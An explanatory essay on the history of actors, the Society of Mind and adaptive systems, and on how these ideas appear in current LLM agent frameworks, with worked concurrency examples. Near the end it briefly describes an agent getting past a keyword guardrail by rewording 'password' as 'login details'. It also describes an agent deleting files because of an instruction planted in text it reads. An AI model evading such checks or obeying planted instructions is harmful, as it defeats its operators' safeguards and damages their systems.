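# Actors, the Society of Mind and adaptive systems: early multi-agent ideas and today's LLM agents

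## What did "agent" mean before language models?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a component that acts independently on what it perceives or on messages from other components. Today the word usually refers to a program built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write code. The idea that many communicating parts can produce intelligent behaviour is much older, and three American researchers each developed a version of it between 1973 and the late 1990s. Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described computation as the work of "actors" that send each other messages. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described the mind as a society of small processes, none of which can think. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, built systems in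 which many simple rules compete to act and the successful ones are combined to make new ones.

Hewitt's and Minsky's proposals are easiest to understand against the picture of problem solving that most AI researchers held at the time.

### One explorer or many specialists

In 1962 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that roams a net of goals like an explorer in open country, "having a single context and taking it with him wherever he goes". A goal net is a main goal broken into subgoals, and those into smaller ones. To build a tower of blocks, for example, a program must find a block, clear whatever sits on top of it, pick it up and place it. Newell's explorer works on one subgoal at a time and keeps track of where it is in the net, what it has tried and what it has found out.

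Hewitt (1976), in *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*, quoted the line as the field's conventional metaphor. He granted that it had led to excellent work. He traced it to the way people wrote problem-solving programs, which was often to ask themselves how they would do the task and then program that. Records of one person solving a problem do not show much happening in parallel, so the programs did not do much in parallel either.

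Hewitt wanted to supplement the single intelligent person with a society of experts, mostly for engineering reasons. Several experts can work at once. Because they must communicate, the knowledge that passes between them is visible, whereas psychologists had found it extremely difficult to discover what goes on inside one expert's head. An expert can demand a justification for another's statement, or ask why it should take on a task. Whoever assigns the task has to specify it well enough to pick the right expert. Hewitt did not test these expected benefits in the memo. Its worked examples are small serial programs, such as one that computes factorials, and he left parallelism to later papers.

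Minsky and his collaborator Seymour Papert lost faith in the explorer because of a robot project in the late 1960s, which Push Singh of the MIT Media Lab describes in *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003). The robot had a camera and a mechanical hand, and it had to copy structures that it saw built from children's blocks. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone; it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. No single method ever worked well by itself, and Minsky concluded that only a society of different kinds of process could possibly be enough.

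That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The robot showed that the methods of the 1960s had to be combined, but a better single method might have been enough. Single networks trained on large collections of images have since become far better at recognising objects than those programs. Still, the conclusion explains why Minsky and Papert thought the explorer would be overwhelmed by ordinary activities like seeing and grasping, long before it reached anything people call a hard problem.

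Hewitt's and Minsky's societies were different from the start. Hewitt's experts hold something like a conversation. According to Singh, Minsky and Papert thought that their agents were too simple to understand the languages of most other agents, and that most messages were too complicated to pass around. Singh also warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because Minsky's agents are narrow specialists, unlike the general-purpose members of a human society.

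### From the 1970s to the 1990s

All three frameworks took shape in the 1970s, and most of their readers met them in the two decades after that.

In late 1972, Hewitt stopped designing Planner, his programming language for AI, when he and his graduate students came up with the actor model. He published it with Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger in 1973 as *A Universal Modular Actor Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*. Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out the genetic algorithm, a search that keeps, recombines and mutates the better members of a population of candidate solutions. From 1978 he combined the genetic algorithm with classifier systems, collections of condition-action rules that post messages and compete to act.

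Minsky's theory is harder to date. It began in conversations with Papert in the early 1970s. Minsky's 1974 paper on "frames", structured packets of knowledge about familiar situations, contains much of the groundwork, and Singh treats frames with attached procedures as the ancestor of the later agents. By 1976 Minsky and Papert had a substantial draft of a book that already described the mind as a community of agents, but they gave it up because the ideas were "not mature enough". Papert moved on to theories of education, while Minsky published parts of the theory in papers from the late 1970s and *The Society of Mind* in 1986.

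By then researchers were studying how several AI programs could solve problems together, in a field called distributed AI and later multi-agent systems. Nils Nilsson, who directed the AI centre at the research institute SRI International, surveyed the new field in 1981 and cited Hewitt's and Minsky's work as part of the case for it. Actors became a subject in theoretical computer science during the 1980s. Holland reached general readers only in the 1990s, with *Hidden Order* (1995) and *Emergence* (1998). Both books are about complex adaptive systems, in which many interacting agents change their behaviour with experience and so change the whole system.

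### Who knew whom

Hewitt and Minsky worked in the same laboratory. Hewitt took his doctorate in mathematics at MIT in 1971 under Papert, with Minsky as another adviser, and then joined the staff. His memo proposing a society of experts came out of the MIT AI Laboratory in the same year that Minsky and Papert had a draft of their book. This overlap makes mutual influence very likely, but the theories were distinct, and Singh is clear that Minsky and Papert's ideas differed a good deal from the systems their students were building.

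Holland worked in Ann Arbor. His link to the other two runs through Gul Agha, whom biographical listings name as a doctoral student of both Holland and Hewitt. Agha submitted his thesis, *Actors* (1985), to the University of Michigan but did most of the research in Hewitt's group at MIT. In the preface, he describes Hewitt's encouragement and criticism as indispensable and thanks Holland for "both intellectual impetus and moral support". In the introduction, he argues that natural systems that learn or adapt, such as brains and ecological communities, are all massively parallel, and cites Holland's 1975 book for the point that the genetic algorithm is parallel too.

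Holland's work gave Agha a reason to study concurrency, the running of many processes at once. But the formal model in the thesis draws far more on Hewitt and on the British computer scientist Robin Milner, who worked on the mathematics of communicating processes. Holland cared most about learning, and an actor has no built-in way to learn from success or failure.

### Four meanings of one word

Hewitt preferred the word "actor", though Singh describes actors as agents and many later writers do the same. An actor is a unit of computation that responds to a message by sending messages, creating more actors and setting how it will handle the next message. Actors can be very small. In the 1976 memo, a list is an actor, and so are a procedure for factorials and the messenger that carries information from one actor to another. Hewitt's group could represent an actor in a computer as a pair of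 references, one to the code it runs and one to a list of the actors it "knows about", meaning those it can reach directly. Nothing in this definition implies intelligence. The experts in Hewitt's society are themselves societies, which can be broken down until only primitive actors remain. More than thirty years later, *Actor Model of Computation* (Hewitt, 2010) still presented actors as the "universal primitives of digital computation", a claim about computing in general, with AI as one use of it.

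Minsky's agent is also small, but it is always part of one mind. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* he wrote that each agent can only do "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all", and that intelligence comes from joining agents in certain special ways. Singh puts each agent at about the size of a subroutine or a data structure. An agency is a group of agents with an ability that none has alone. Minsky chose the two words because English had no standard way to separate two views of the same machinery. From outside, the part of the robot that builds towers is a single agent, Builder. From inside, it is an agency that includes Move, See, Grasp and other agents. The same process can therefore be called an agent or an agency, depending on the point of view.

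For Holland, the unit's key feature is that it adapts. In a classifier system the unit is a rule that posts a message or takes an action when a message of a certain form is present. Rules that contribute to success gain strength, and the genetic algorithm makes new rules out of strong ones. In *Hidden Order* Holland used "agent" for a larger unit, an individual with a whole set of such rules, such as an animal in an ecosystem or a firm in an economy. Much of an agent's environment consists of other agents, which are adapting as well. An actor can also change its behaviour, but only in ways that its program specifies.

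Distributed AI gave the word a fourth meaning, the one that lasted. In *Distributed Artificial Intelligence* (1981), Nilsson of SRI used "agent" for a complete AI system that is semiautonomous, has at best a partial view of the problem and can contribute only part of the solution. One of his examples is a group of small unmanned submarines that track an enemy submarine. Some keep sensors on the target while others radio its position to aircraft. Each agent plans its own actions, which can include telling another agent something or asking it something.

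To do this well, an agent needs a model of what the other agents believe, and much of Nilsson's paper is about how hard that model is to write down. Suppose agent A works out that agent B believes a certain ship is in either the Mediterranean or the Baltic. This could mean that B is unsure where the ship is, or that B is sure and A does not know which sea B has in mind. A good plan for A depends on which it is, because asking B would help only in the second case. The obvious method, storing a copy of B's database inside A, cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

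An agent in this sense is many orders of magnitude bigger than an actor or one of Minsky's agents, and you could build one out of either. Nilsson still counted Hewitt and Minsky as allies, because he suspected that a sufficiently intelligent system would have to be so complex that it could only function as many loosely coupled subsystems. He summarized their ideas as "no AI without DAI" (distributed AI). This is a large part of why actors and societies of mind are counted as ancestors of multi-agent systems, even though the units they describe are of a different kind.

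### What an LLM agent is

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that puts the model in a loop and lets it choose actions. The program gives the model a text that states a goal and lists the available actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code. The model's reply names an action. The program carries it out, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer. The accumulated text is the agent's context.

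A single LLM agent is therefore fairly similar to Newell's explorer. It moves from one subgoal to the next and carries a single context throughout.

An LLM agent team is several LLM agents working on one task. Often one of them, the orchestrator, divides the task among the others and combines their results. Suppose an online shop has become slow and its owner asks a team to find out why. The orchestrator assigns one worker to read every change programmers made to the site's code in the past week and another to read the server's logs. Each worker starts with a fresh context that contains little besides its assignment, runs its own loop and sends back a short report. The first has found a change that makes the product page query the database once for every item on it instead of once in total. The second has found that the slowdown began on Tuesday at 2 p.m. The orchestrator checks when the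 change went live, finds that it was a few minutes before the slowdown began, and tells the owner.

*The Blackboard Is Back* (2026), a blog essay on tianpan.co, says that teams of LLM agents are converging on a design with a lead agent and a set of workers. It compares this design with Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built between 1971 and 1976 out of many unreliable specialist programs.

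Of the older meanings, the one from distributed AI fits the two workers best. Each is a whole program with a partial view of the problem, and each supplies part of the answer. They fit Minsky's meaning poorly, since either worker could have done the other's job, and the same model may well be running in all three roles with different instructions. The distributed AI meaning also fits only in part. Nilsson and his colleagues deliberately avoided a rigid hierarchy, because they wanted whichever agent knew most about a problem to contribute most to solving it, whereas in the shop example the orchestrator is in charge from the start, before any agent has read the logs.

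## How does the actor model work?

When an actor in Hewitt's model receives a message, it can send messages, create new actors and set its behaviour for the next message. It can do several of these at once, but nothing else. Every actor has an address where it receives messages, and it can send messages only to actors whose addresses it has. The actors it already knows about are called its acquaintances.

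This compact form comes from Agha, who treated an actor as a mathematical function of the incoming message. In 1973, Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger had described an actor in *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* as something that "plays a role on cue according to a script". Their main claim was that lists, functions, databases and running processes are all special cases of one kind of object, and that programs can use them all the same way, by sending a message.

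Even arithmetic can be done by passing messages. In an example from *Laws for Communicating Parallel Processes* (Hewitt and Baker, 1976), adding 3 and 4 takes two messages. The first carries the two numbers and a reply address to an addition actor. The second carries the answer, 7, to that address. The first message has to include the reply address because the addition actor has no other way to find out where to send the answer. Agha calls the actor at that address the customer.

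An actor can get another actor's address in only three ways: its creator supplied the address, a message contained it, or the actor created the other actor itself. Because messages can contain addresses, the connections between actors can change as the program runs. In Agha's example, a manager sends print jobs to whichever of two printers is free. If the office buys a third printer, the manager can start using it after somebody sends the manager the printer's address.

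### Delivery and order

Actors communicate asynchronously, so the sender carries on without waiting for the recipient to be ready. Agha points out that if the sender had to wait, as a telephone caller does, an actor could never send a message to itself, which recursive programs need to do. It would wait forever for itself to be free. In Agha's version, every actor therefore has a mail queue that holds messages in the order they arrive.

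The order in which messages arrive is undetermined, even when one actor sends them one after the other. A programmer who needs them in sequence has to number them and make the recipient hold each one until the earlier ones have arrived. Agha left this to the programmer because a network can keep messages in order most easily by always sending them along the same route, which makes it hard to send them around a broken processor or move work away from a busy one.

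Agha's model guarantees that every message eventually arrives, but sets no limit on how long it takes. For example, a stopwatch actor can count by repeatedly sending itself the message "go". It never runs out of messages, but a "reset" from outside is still certain to arrive. Real networks lose messages, and Hewitt's 2010 restatement of the model requires only that the system make its best effort to deliver them. An actor that has made a request gets either the response or an error.

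### Two withdrawals from one account

Suppose a bank account holds 100, and two requests come in at the same moment, one to withdraw 70 and the other to withdraw 50. In conventional programming the balance is often a number in memory that several programs can read and change. Each request has its own program, which reads the balance, checks that there is enough money, pays out and writes down the new balance. Unless the programmer takes precautions, the steps of the two programs can interleave:

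| Step | Program A (withdraw 70) | Program B (withdraw 50) | Balance in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 is available; pays out, writes 30 | | 30 |
| 4 | | 50 is available; pays out, writes 50 | 50 |

The bank has paid out 120 from an account that held 100, and its records show that 50 is left. Programmers call this a lost update, because B has overwritten A's change. The usual remedy is a lock, which a program takes before reading the balance and releases after writing the new one. Locks work as long as every program that touches the balance uses them correctly. Agha similarly objected that shared variables leave the coordination to the programmer and do not protect the data against improper operations.

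In the actor version, the balance belongs to an account actor, and no other actor can read or change it directly. Both requests go to the account's address. Suppose the request for 70 arrives first. The account compares 70 with 100, sends the first customer a confirmation and sets its next behaviour to that of an account holding 30. It then takes the second request and sends back a refusal, because 50 is more than 30. If the request for 50 arrives first, the account pays it, has 50 left and refuses the request for 70. The balance is correct in both cases, but the order of arrival determines which customer gets the money.

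The order in which messages arrive often makes no difference. In Hewitt's 2010 example, an account holding 6 euros receives withdrawals of 1 and 2 euros, which leave 3 euros whichever comes first. The order matters in this section's example only because the account cannot cover both requests.

Handling one message at a time also causes less delay than it might seem, because the account can start on the second request as soon as it has worked out its new balance, even if it is still sending the first customer a confirmation.

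Message passing alone does not prevent lost updates. Suppose the account accepted only two messages, "what is your balance?" and "set your balance to this". Two customers withdrawing 70 and 50 could each receive the answer 100, then send back 30 and 50. The bank would again lose money, even without shared memory. The account actor avoids this because it handles a whole withdrawal, including the check, as a single message. Agha shows the same problem with a stored number that offers only "fetch" and "store". He solves it by putting another actor, a receptionist, between the number and the outside world, which accepts only complete operations. A receptionist for a shared bank account can also finish one customer's whole session at a cash machine before it lets in anyone else.

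Sometimes an account needs another actor's reply to work out its new balance. In Agha's example, a current account draws on a savings account when it runs short. The current account cannot set its next behaviour until the savings account replies, but it cannot accept the reply without a next behaviour. Agha solves this by having the current account switch to a temporary behaviour, in which it stores every message except one that specifies its next behaviour. The current account also creates a new actor to wait for the savings account's reply. This actor sends the result to the customer and the new behaviour to the current account.

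### Why there is no global state

If a computer has one processor and one memory, you can in principle stop it and list the value of every variable. This list is the global state. In the early 1970s, theorists often defined the meaning of a program by how each instruction changes the global state. Hewitt and colleagues rejected this approach with the slogan "Global state considered harmful". They argued that such a definition has to account for everything an instruction leaves unchanged, even if the instruction changes only one small thing, and has to define what "at the same time" means for distant parts of the system.

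Hewitt and Baker worked out how to order events without a global clock. Their basic event is the arrival of a message at an actor. One event comes before another if an actor received the first message and sent the second in response, or if both messages arrived at the same actor and the first arrived earlier, since an actor receives messages one at a time. Two events have an order only if one of these links, or a chain of them, leads from one to the other. In the account example, the two requests have an order because they arrive at the same actor. The confirmation and the refusal go to different customers, and neither leads to the other, so the model does not define which customer heard first.

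Hewitt and Baker's laws exclude histories that no physical machine could produce. No event can come before itself through any chain of links, and only finitely many events can lie between any two events. Without the second law, a machine could take one microsecond over its first step, half a microsecond over its second, a quarter over its third and so on, and finish an infinite calculation in two microseconds. A storage cell could also receive 1, then a half, then a quarter, without end, followed by a request for its contents. The only plausible reply would be zero, a value that was never stored.

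Agha compares the lack of a common clock to special relativity, where observers can disagree about the order of distant events. He still describes whole systems mathematically, as a collection of actors plus the messages they have yet to process. But each description takes the viewpoint of an imaginary observer, and another observer could record the same computation in a different order. A programmer who wants a common clock can build one with a master actor that signals all the others to take a step, waits until every one of them has reported back, and then sends the next signal. All the actors then move at the pace of the slowest, even those that don't need its results.

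### Contracts, schedulers and bankers

The 1973 paper contains a good deal besides message passing. Hewitt and colleagues surrounded every actor with helpers, which are actors too.

One of these is the actor's intention, also called its contract. When a message arrives, the intention checks that the message and its context meet the conditions for the actor to do its job. How the actor then fulfils the contract "is its own business". In the account example, a request to withdraw minus 50 would pass the test against the balance, since minus 50 is less than 100, and the account would end up with 150. An intention that requires a positive amount would catch this error.

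An actor can also have monitors, which look over each message sent to it. Its scheduler decides when it acts on a message, and can negotiate with another actor that tries to take control of the scheduler's actor. Its banker keeps track of the computing time and storage it uses. When one actor sends another a message, the sender's banker first approves the use of these resources. The recipient's scheduler, monitors and intention then handle the message in turn before the recipient can "get some real work done".

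If every actor has a banker and the banker is an actor, then the banker needs a banker, and so on, and nothing would ever happen. Hewitt and colleagues saw this problem and answered that the system only has to behave as if all the checks took place. They were still building the implementation and gave no measurements of the checks' overhead. Agha's definition of an actor includes none of these helpers, so in his version a programmer who wants a contract or a budget has to build it out of ordinary actors.

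An actor can affect another only by sending it a message, and it needs the other actor's address to do so. A customer who holds the account's address can ask for money but cannot change the balance directly. The 1973 paper also controls access through what Hewitt and colleagues called "use", in which actors "will work only for actors which have the authority to use them". Having an actor's address may therefore not be enough to use it, so programs can hand out addresses freely.

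All this works only if nobody can guess or forge an address. In 2010 Hewitt suggested protecting addresses with encryption, or with memory hardware that tags every word. A more basic problem is that an actor with full authority can use it for a bad purpose. Hewitt and colleagues listed intent and trust as the most important issues they had left unsolved.

### Proofs about actors

Contracts made possible a method of proof that Hewitt and colleagues called actor induction. Suppose that every message from outside a system satisfies its recipient's contract. Suppose also that each actor, whenever its own contract is satisfied, sends only messages that satisfy their recipients' contracts. Then every message in the computation satisfies its recipient's contract.

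Hewitt's 2010 version concerns a single actor. If the actor has a property when it is created, and if having that property when one message arrives means that it still has it when the next arrives, then it always has it. For example, the account starts with 100 and refuses any withdrawal larger than its balance, and deposits of positive amounts only increase its balance. So it is never overdrawn, and you can show this without checking the possible orders in which thousands of requests might arrive.

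### What the model leaves out

Proofs of this kind can't catch mistakes in the contracts themselves, which people have to write. The model also doesn't specify what a message means. If one programmer writes "withdraw 70" in euros and the account's programmer counts in dollars, every message arrives and the contract holds, but the customer gets the wrong amount. Agha says explicitly that his guarantee covers only delivery, so an actor may ignore every message it receives.

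The model also has no concept of a common goal. Each actor in a large system can behave exactly as its designer specified while the system never produces anything useful. Hewitt later took up some of these problems in his work on open systems and on scientific communities as a pattern for programs.

Actors can also get stuck waiting for each other indefinitely. Suppose the savings account also draws on the current account when it runs short, and both run short at the same moment. Each stores its incoming messages, including the other's request, until it receives the result of its own, so neither request is answered. Agha argues that deadlock in the strict sense, where no process can communicate, still cannot occur, since an actor always has a next behaviour and can always accept another message.

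Agha illustrates deadlock with a standard puzzle about five philosophers at a round table with five chopsticks between them. If each philosopher picks up the chopstick on the right and then waits for the one on the left, which a neighbour is holding, nobody eats. A waiter who never lets more than four of them try to eat at once would prevent this, but the designer has to foresee the deadlock, and in a large system everything has to go through the waiter. Agha prefers to let the philosophers ask questions. A chopstick in use can still reply with its holder's name, so a philosopher can follow the trail around the table back to himself, and then negotiate.

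Database designers had similarly concluded that detecting and breaking deadlocks is more practical than trying to avoid them all, because a database may have millions of items that a transaction could lock and nobody can tell in advance which ones it will need. This method requires waiting actors to keep answering questions, though, and the two bank accounts above stop answering while they wait.

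### From PLASMA to Akka

The first actor languages were research tools. Hewitt's group ran PLASMA ("PLANNER-like System Modeled on Actors") on top of the programming language Lisp. Henry Lieberman, Dan Theriault and others at MIT followed it with Act1, which Hewitt later called "rather inefficient and not suitable for applications".

Two offshoots of the actor model did better. In 1975 Gerald Sussman and Guy Steele, also at MIT, built Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, to understand actors. They concluded that actors were the same thing as the functions of the lambda calculus, a much older mathematical model of computation. Hewitt disagreed because their reduction left out the order in which messages arrive. Scheme became a widely used teaching language. In a 1993 lecture, Robin Milner, whose mathematics had influenced Agha, credited Hewitt with the idea that values, operations on values and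 processes should all be the same kind of thing, and said he had adopted it as a goal for his own theory.

The best-known industrial language that resembles the actor model is Erlang, which engineers at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson developed in the 1980s. The lecture slides *4.1 erlang concurrency* (Bieniusa and Schimpf, 2020) list its principles: everything is a process, processes share no resources and interact only by passing messages, and you can send a message to any process whose name you know. These principles are close to Hewitt's, though the vocabulary differs.

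Erlang's designers seem not to have based the language on the actor model. Robert Virding (2014), one of its creators, wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Erlang is not a implementation of the Actor model* that "we had never heard of the actor model, at least I hadn't". He named as an influence an Ericsson version of Pascal that already had processes and messages. Two days later he added that the team had been lucky not to know the theory, since otherwise they would probably still be arguing about whether they were following it. A post in *Handle_call and Actor Model*, a thread on a forum for the related language Elixir, is less definite. Its writer, who also speaks as one of the designers, cannot remember whether they knew of actors in 1985 and "might have heard of it without knowing what it was". The post traces Erlang's messaging to the language Smalltalk and to Tony Hoare's theory of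 Communicating Sequential Processes.

These recollections date from decades later, but they agree that the Ericsson engineers did not work from the actor model. Their work was still not fully independent of it, because of Smalltalk. In 1973 Hewitt and colleagues thanked Smalltalk's designer, Alan Kay, for stressing the importance of passing messages, and according to Hewitt, Kay had himself drawn on Planner, Hewitt's earlier language. So the engineers probably arrived at something like actors without reading about them, using an idea about messages that had already passed between Kay and Hewitt.

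Unlike the actor model, Erlang also keeps messages from one process to another in the order they were sent, which Hewitt considered an unnecessary overhead. It lets programmers link processes, so that when one fails the others find out and can respond. Agha's actors have no such mechanism, and a telephone exchange needs one to keep running.

Akka, a library for Java and Scala that the programmer Jonas Bonér first released in 2009, combines the two traditions. It calls its components actors and, like Erlang, has supervisors that restart them when they crash. Microsoft's Orleans, from 2010, starts a copy of an actor when a message arrives for it, unless one is already running. Some LLM agent frameworks also build on actors.

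Most of these systems give each actor a mailbox and have it process its messages one at a time, much as Agha described. Hewitt considered this a special case because, if everything is an actor, the mailbox must be one too and would need its own mailbox.

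## Do LLM agent frameworks use the actor model?

Some do, including AutoGen, whose developers at Microsoft documented the choice. AutoGen is a framework for building teams of LLM agents, first released in autumn 2023. In the early versions, agents worked together mainly by chatting. According to Microsoft's *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* (2024), users found this easy to start with, but later wanted ordered workflows and interfaces other than chat, and had trouble debugging and scaling their agent teams.

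In early 2024 the AutoGen team experimented with other architectures and "ended up adopting an actor model", as Gagan Bansal recalled in *AutoGen v0.4*, a talk for Microsoft Research. AutoGen 0.4, a complete redesign, came out in January 2025.

Microsoft gave mostly engineering reasons for using the actor model in AutoGen. Developers could combine agents written in different programming languages, spread them over many machines and watch the messages between them. Hewitt expected a benefit close to the last of these from his society of experts in 1976. But Bansal introduced the actor model simply as a well-known way to program concurrent systems, and Microsoft's documentation links to Wikipedia for a definition. So AutoGen got its design from the actor model, but apparently through general software engineering rather than Hewitt's work on AI.

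AutoGen implements actors in its bottom layer, AutoGen Core. According to Microsoft's *Agent and Agent Runtime*, each agent has an identifier and a handler for each type of message it accepts. A program called the runtime delivers the messages and, like Orleans, creates an agent when the first message for it arrives. Hewitt and colleagues considered it an advantage that actors could send messages to each other directly, without an intermediary, whereas Microsoft considered central delivery an advantage because it gives developers one place to observe everything.

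Other platforms use actors to run LLM agents. The company behind Akka has sold such a platform since 2025. Dapr Agents, an open-source framework from the same year, uses actors that follow the Orleans design. Its developers claim that it can run thousands of agents on a single processor core, which is plausible because an LLM agent spends most of its time waiting for a model that runs elsewhere. Developers can also build agents from the long-lived workers known as actors in the Python library Ray, or from processes in Elixir, which runs on Erlang's virtual machine.

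### What Microsoft changed next

Within a year of releasing AutoGen 0.4, Microsoft launched a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, built by the same teams. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes the company as saying that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features.

According to Microsoft's migration guide, AutoGen Core was "too complex for most users", while the simpler layer on top of it became limiting for complex behaviour. Agent Framework therefore replaces both with a workflow, a graph whose nodes are units of work called executors and whose edges carry typed messages between them.

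Executors still send each other messages and can keep private state, as actors do. But a workflow's graph is fixed once a developer builds it, whereas an actor can write to any address it receives in a message. Agents are also stateless by default. A separate session object holds the conversation so far, and the caller passes it in each time, whereas an actor keeps its own memory.

Stateless agents can be called in parallel without corrupting shared memory, because the calls don't share any. In AutoGen, a developer who let an orchestrator use another agent as a tool had to turn off parallel calls, because two calls to the same agent could interfere with each other.

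Executors can also read and change shared data, which Microsoft recommends when passing messages would be impractical or inefficient. In its example, one executor stores a file's text and sends the next executor only the file's identifier.

Agent Framework at first ran all of a workflow's executors in one process. By May 2026, an add-on could run them on different machines, according to a post on durable workflows (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft had given scale as a reason for adopting actors, but the add-on let workflows scale without an actor core.

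### One question in two designs

Agent Framework and LangGraph, a popular framework from LangChain, both run workflows in supersteps, a method they take from Pregel, Google's system for computing on very large graphs. In each superstep, the framework runs every node that has new input, waits for all of them to finish, and only then makes the results available to other nodes. This is much like the master actor that Agha described for programmers who want a common clock. LangChain calls LangGraph's nodes "actors", but they read and write shared channels instead of sending messages to each other's addresses.

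The post on durable workflows gives an example that works in either design. One executor receives the question "Why is the sky blue?" and passes it to two LLM agents, a physicist and a chemist, and an aggregator combines their answers. Suppose a fact-checker also reviews the chemist's answer before it reaches the aggregator. The physicist takes 40 seconds, and the chemist and the fact-checker take 10 seconds each.

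| Time | Actors | Supersteps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | physicist and chemist start | physicist and chemist start |
| 10 s | chemist finishes; fact-checker starts | chemist finishes; fact-checker has to wait |
| 20 s | fact-checker finishes | |
| 40 s | physicist finishes; aggregator starts | physicist finishes; fact-checker starts |
| 50 s | | fact-checker finishes; aggregator starts |

The actor version is 10 seconds faster, but the developer has to make the aggregator store the first answer until the second arrives and set a time limit in case the physicist never replies. With supersteps, the framework handles the waiting. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* suggests avoiding the delay by putting the chemist and the fact-checker into one executor so that they share a superstep.

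The pause between supersteps is also a convenient time to save the state of the whole workflow, so that it can resume after a crash. The saved copy is useful for recovery even though it is a global state, which Hewitt and colleagues rejected as a way to define what programs mean. However, LangChain's *Graph API* warns that an interrupted node runs again from its beginning, so a node that had already sent an email might send it twice.

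Microsoft also promises that a workflow with the same input always executes in the same order. This can only be true of the steps the framework itself controls, because an agent's reply may differ between runs and change what happens next. For example, a reviewer agent's reply might decide whether a draft goes to the editor or back to the writer.

LangGraph keeps its shared state in named slots, and by default a new value replaces the old one. LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* explains that if two nodes write to the same slot in one superstep, the program stops with an error unless the developer has supplied a function that merges the values. The physicist and the chemist could write to the same slot if the function put both answers in a list.

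A merge function is not always enough. Suppose two agents see a bank balance of 100 and approve withdrawals of 70 and 50. If the function subtracts both, no update is lost, but the account ends up at minus 20. The account actor would have prevented this.

### Two coding agents and one file

Neither design protects anything outside the framework, such as the files that coding agents edit. A conventional program may read a value and write it back within microseconds, but an LLM agent generates text for seconds or minutes between reading a file and writing to it, so lost updates are much more likely.

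Suppose agent A is adding gift cards to an online shop's checkout code while agent B corrects the tax rounding. Both read the same file. A saves its version after two minutes. B saves its own a minute later, based on the original file, and overwrites A's gift card code. If no test covers gift cards, all the tests pass and both agents report success.

One contributor to a LangChain forum thread, *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, had this problem and then tested it with five Claude Code agents on one repository. About 24% of the intended changes disappeared, including all of one agent's login routes, yet the program still built without errors. This was a single informal test, and the share lost would depend on how often the agents' tasks overlapped.

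Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from the Chinese company ByteDance, and measured the cost of two remedies from database design. Locks, which keep other agents away from the data while one agent works, raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshots let agents work freely, but an agent has to redo its work if the data it read has changed in the meantime. On one workload, snapshots used about 8% more tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for.

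Programmers have long used version-control systems such as Git to give everyone a separate working copy. A and B each get their own copy of the whole repository, and neither can touch the other's files. This restores the isolation that actors have. Hewitt and colleagues had a related device in 1973, the extension world. A program could suppose that John was on flight 34 by adding this to an extension of its database, which left the original unchanged. Unlike a working copy, which stays the same until someone updates it, the extension reflected later changes to the original.

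Eventually the copies have to be merged. Git compares each version with the one that both agents started from. If A and B changed different parts of the file, Git keeps both changes, so in the shop example the merged file has both the gift cards and the tax correction. If they changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict, and a person or another agent has to resolve it.

Conflicts that Git can't detect are harder to handle. Suppose A changes a function to return prices in cents instead of euros, and updates every existing use of it. Meanwhile B, in another file, adds a new use that expects euros. No lines overlap, so the merge succeeds, and the shop charges some customers a hundred times too much. The agents need to test the merged program as well as their own copies, and the tests have to cover the new code.

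### The provisions of 1973

LLM agent frameworks now have something like the contracts, monitors, schedulers, bankers and access control of the 1973 paper, usually in a weaker form.

In Agent Framework, the types of an executor's input and output are its contract, and in the version for Microsoft's .NET platform the compiler rejects a workflow whose types don't match. A type check ensures that a step for cancelling orders receives an order, but a contract in Hewitt's sense could also check that the order has not already shipped. The check is weaker still between LLM agents, because their messages are usually plain text and any text will pass.

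The closest thing to monitors is middleware, code that runs before and after each call to an agent or a tool. In Microsoft's example, it blocks any tool call whose arguments contain the word "password". *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can make such guardrails trigger reliably, but nothing guarantees that the model will behave accordingly. Microsoft's guardrail would block every such call, but it wouldn't stop the agent from trying again with "login details".

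LLM agent frameworks often lack schedulers. Unlike an actor, an agent in Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon Web Services, accepts no new call while it is working. A second call produces a *ConcurrentInvocationError*, which Strands Agents describes as a way to prevent "state corruption", and the caller has to wait and try again. La Malfa and colleagues found that LLM agents tend to run in strict sequence or in parallel batches and seldom as independent processes. AutoGen 0.4 was an exception.

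Hewitt's banker approved the resources a message would use before an actor sent it. Most of the limits built into today's frameworks count steps instead. LangGraph stops a run after 10,007 supersteps unless the developer sets another limit, which will end an infinite loop but possibly only after running up a large bill. The migration guide's example of an orchestrated team sets a stricter limit of 20 rounds. To limit resources as the banker did, a developer can write middleware that adds up the tokens used and blocks the next call when the budget runs out.

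Protection has changed the most. An actor's address protects it only if nobody can guess the address, but an AutoGen Core identifier is two ordinary strings, such as "my_agent" and "default". Many frameworks also keep all their agents as objects inside one process. *Quine* (2026), which proposes running each LLM agent as a separate operating-system process, argues that such frameworks only simulate fault isolation, which an operating system could enforce.

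The tools matter more than the identifiers. In the actor model, the worker that reads the slow shop's server logs would get the address of an actor that only returns log lines. A framework can do the same by giving the worker a single tool. But developers often give coding agents a tool that runs any command, usually with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. The worker could then delete the logs or the shop itself, either by mistake or because someone had planted an instruction in the text it was reading. This raises the problems of intent and trust, which Hewitt and colleagues had left unsolved.

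### What the proofs don't cover

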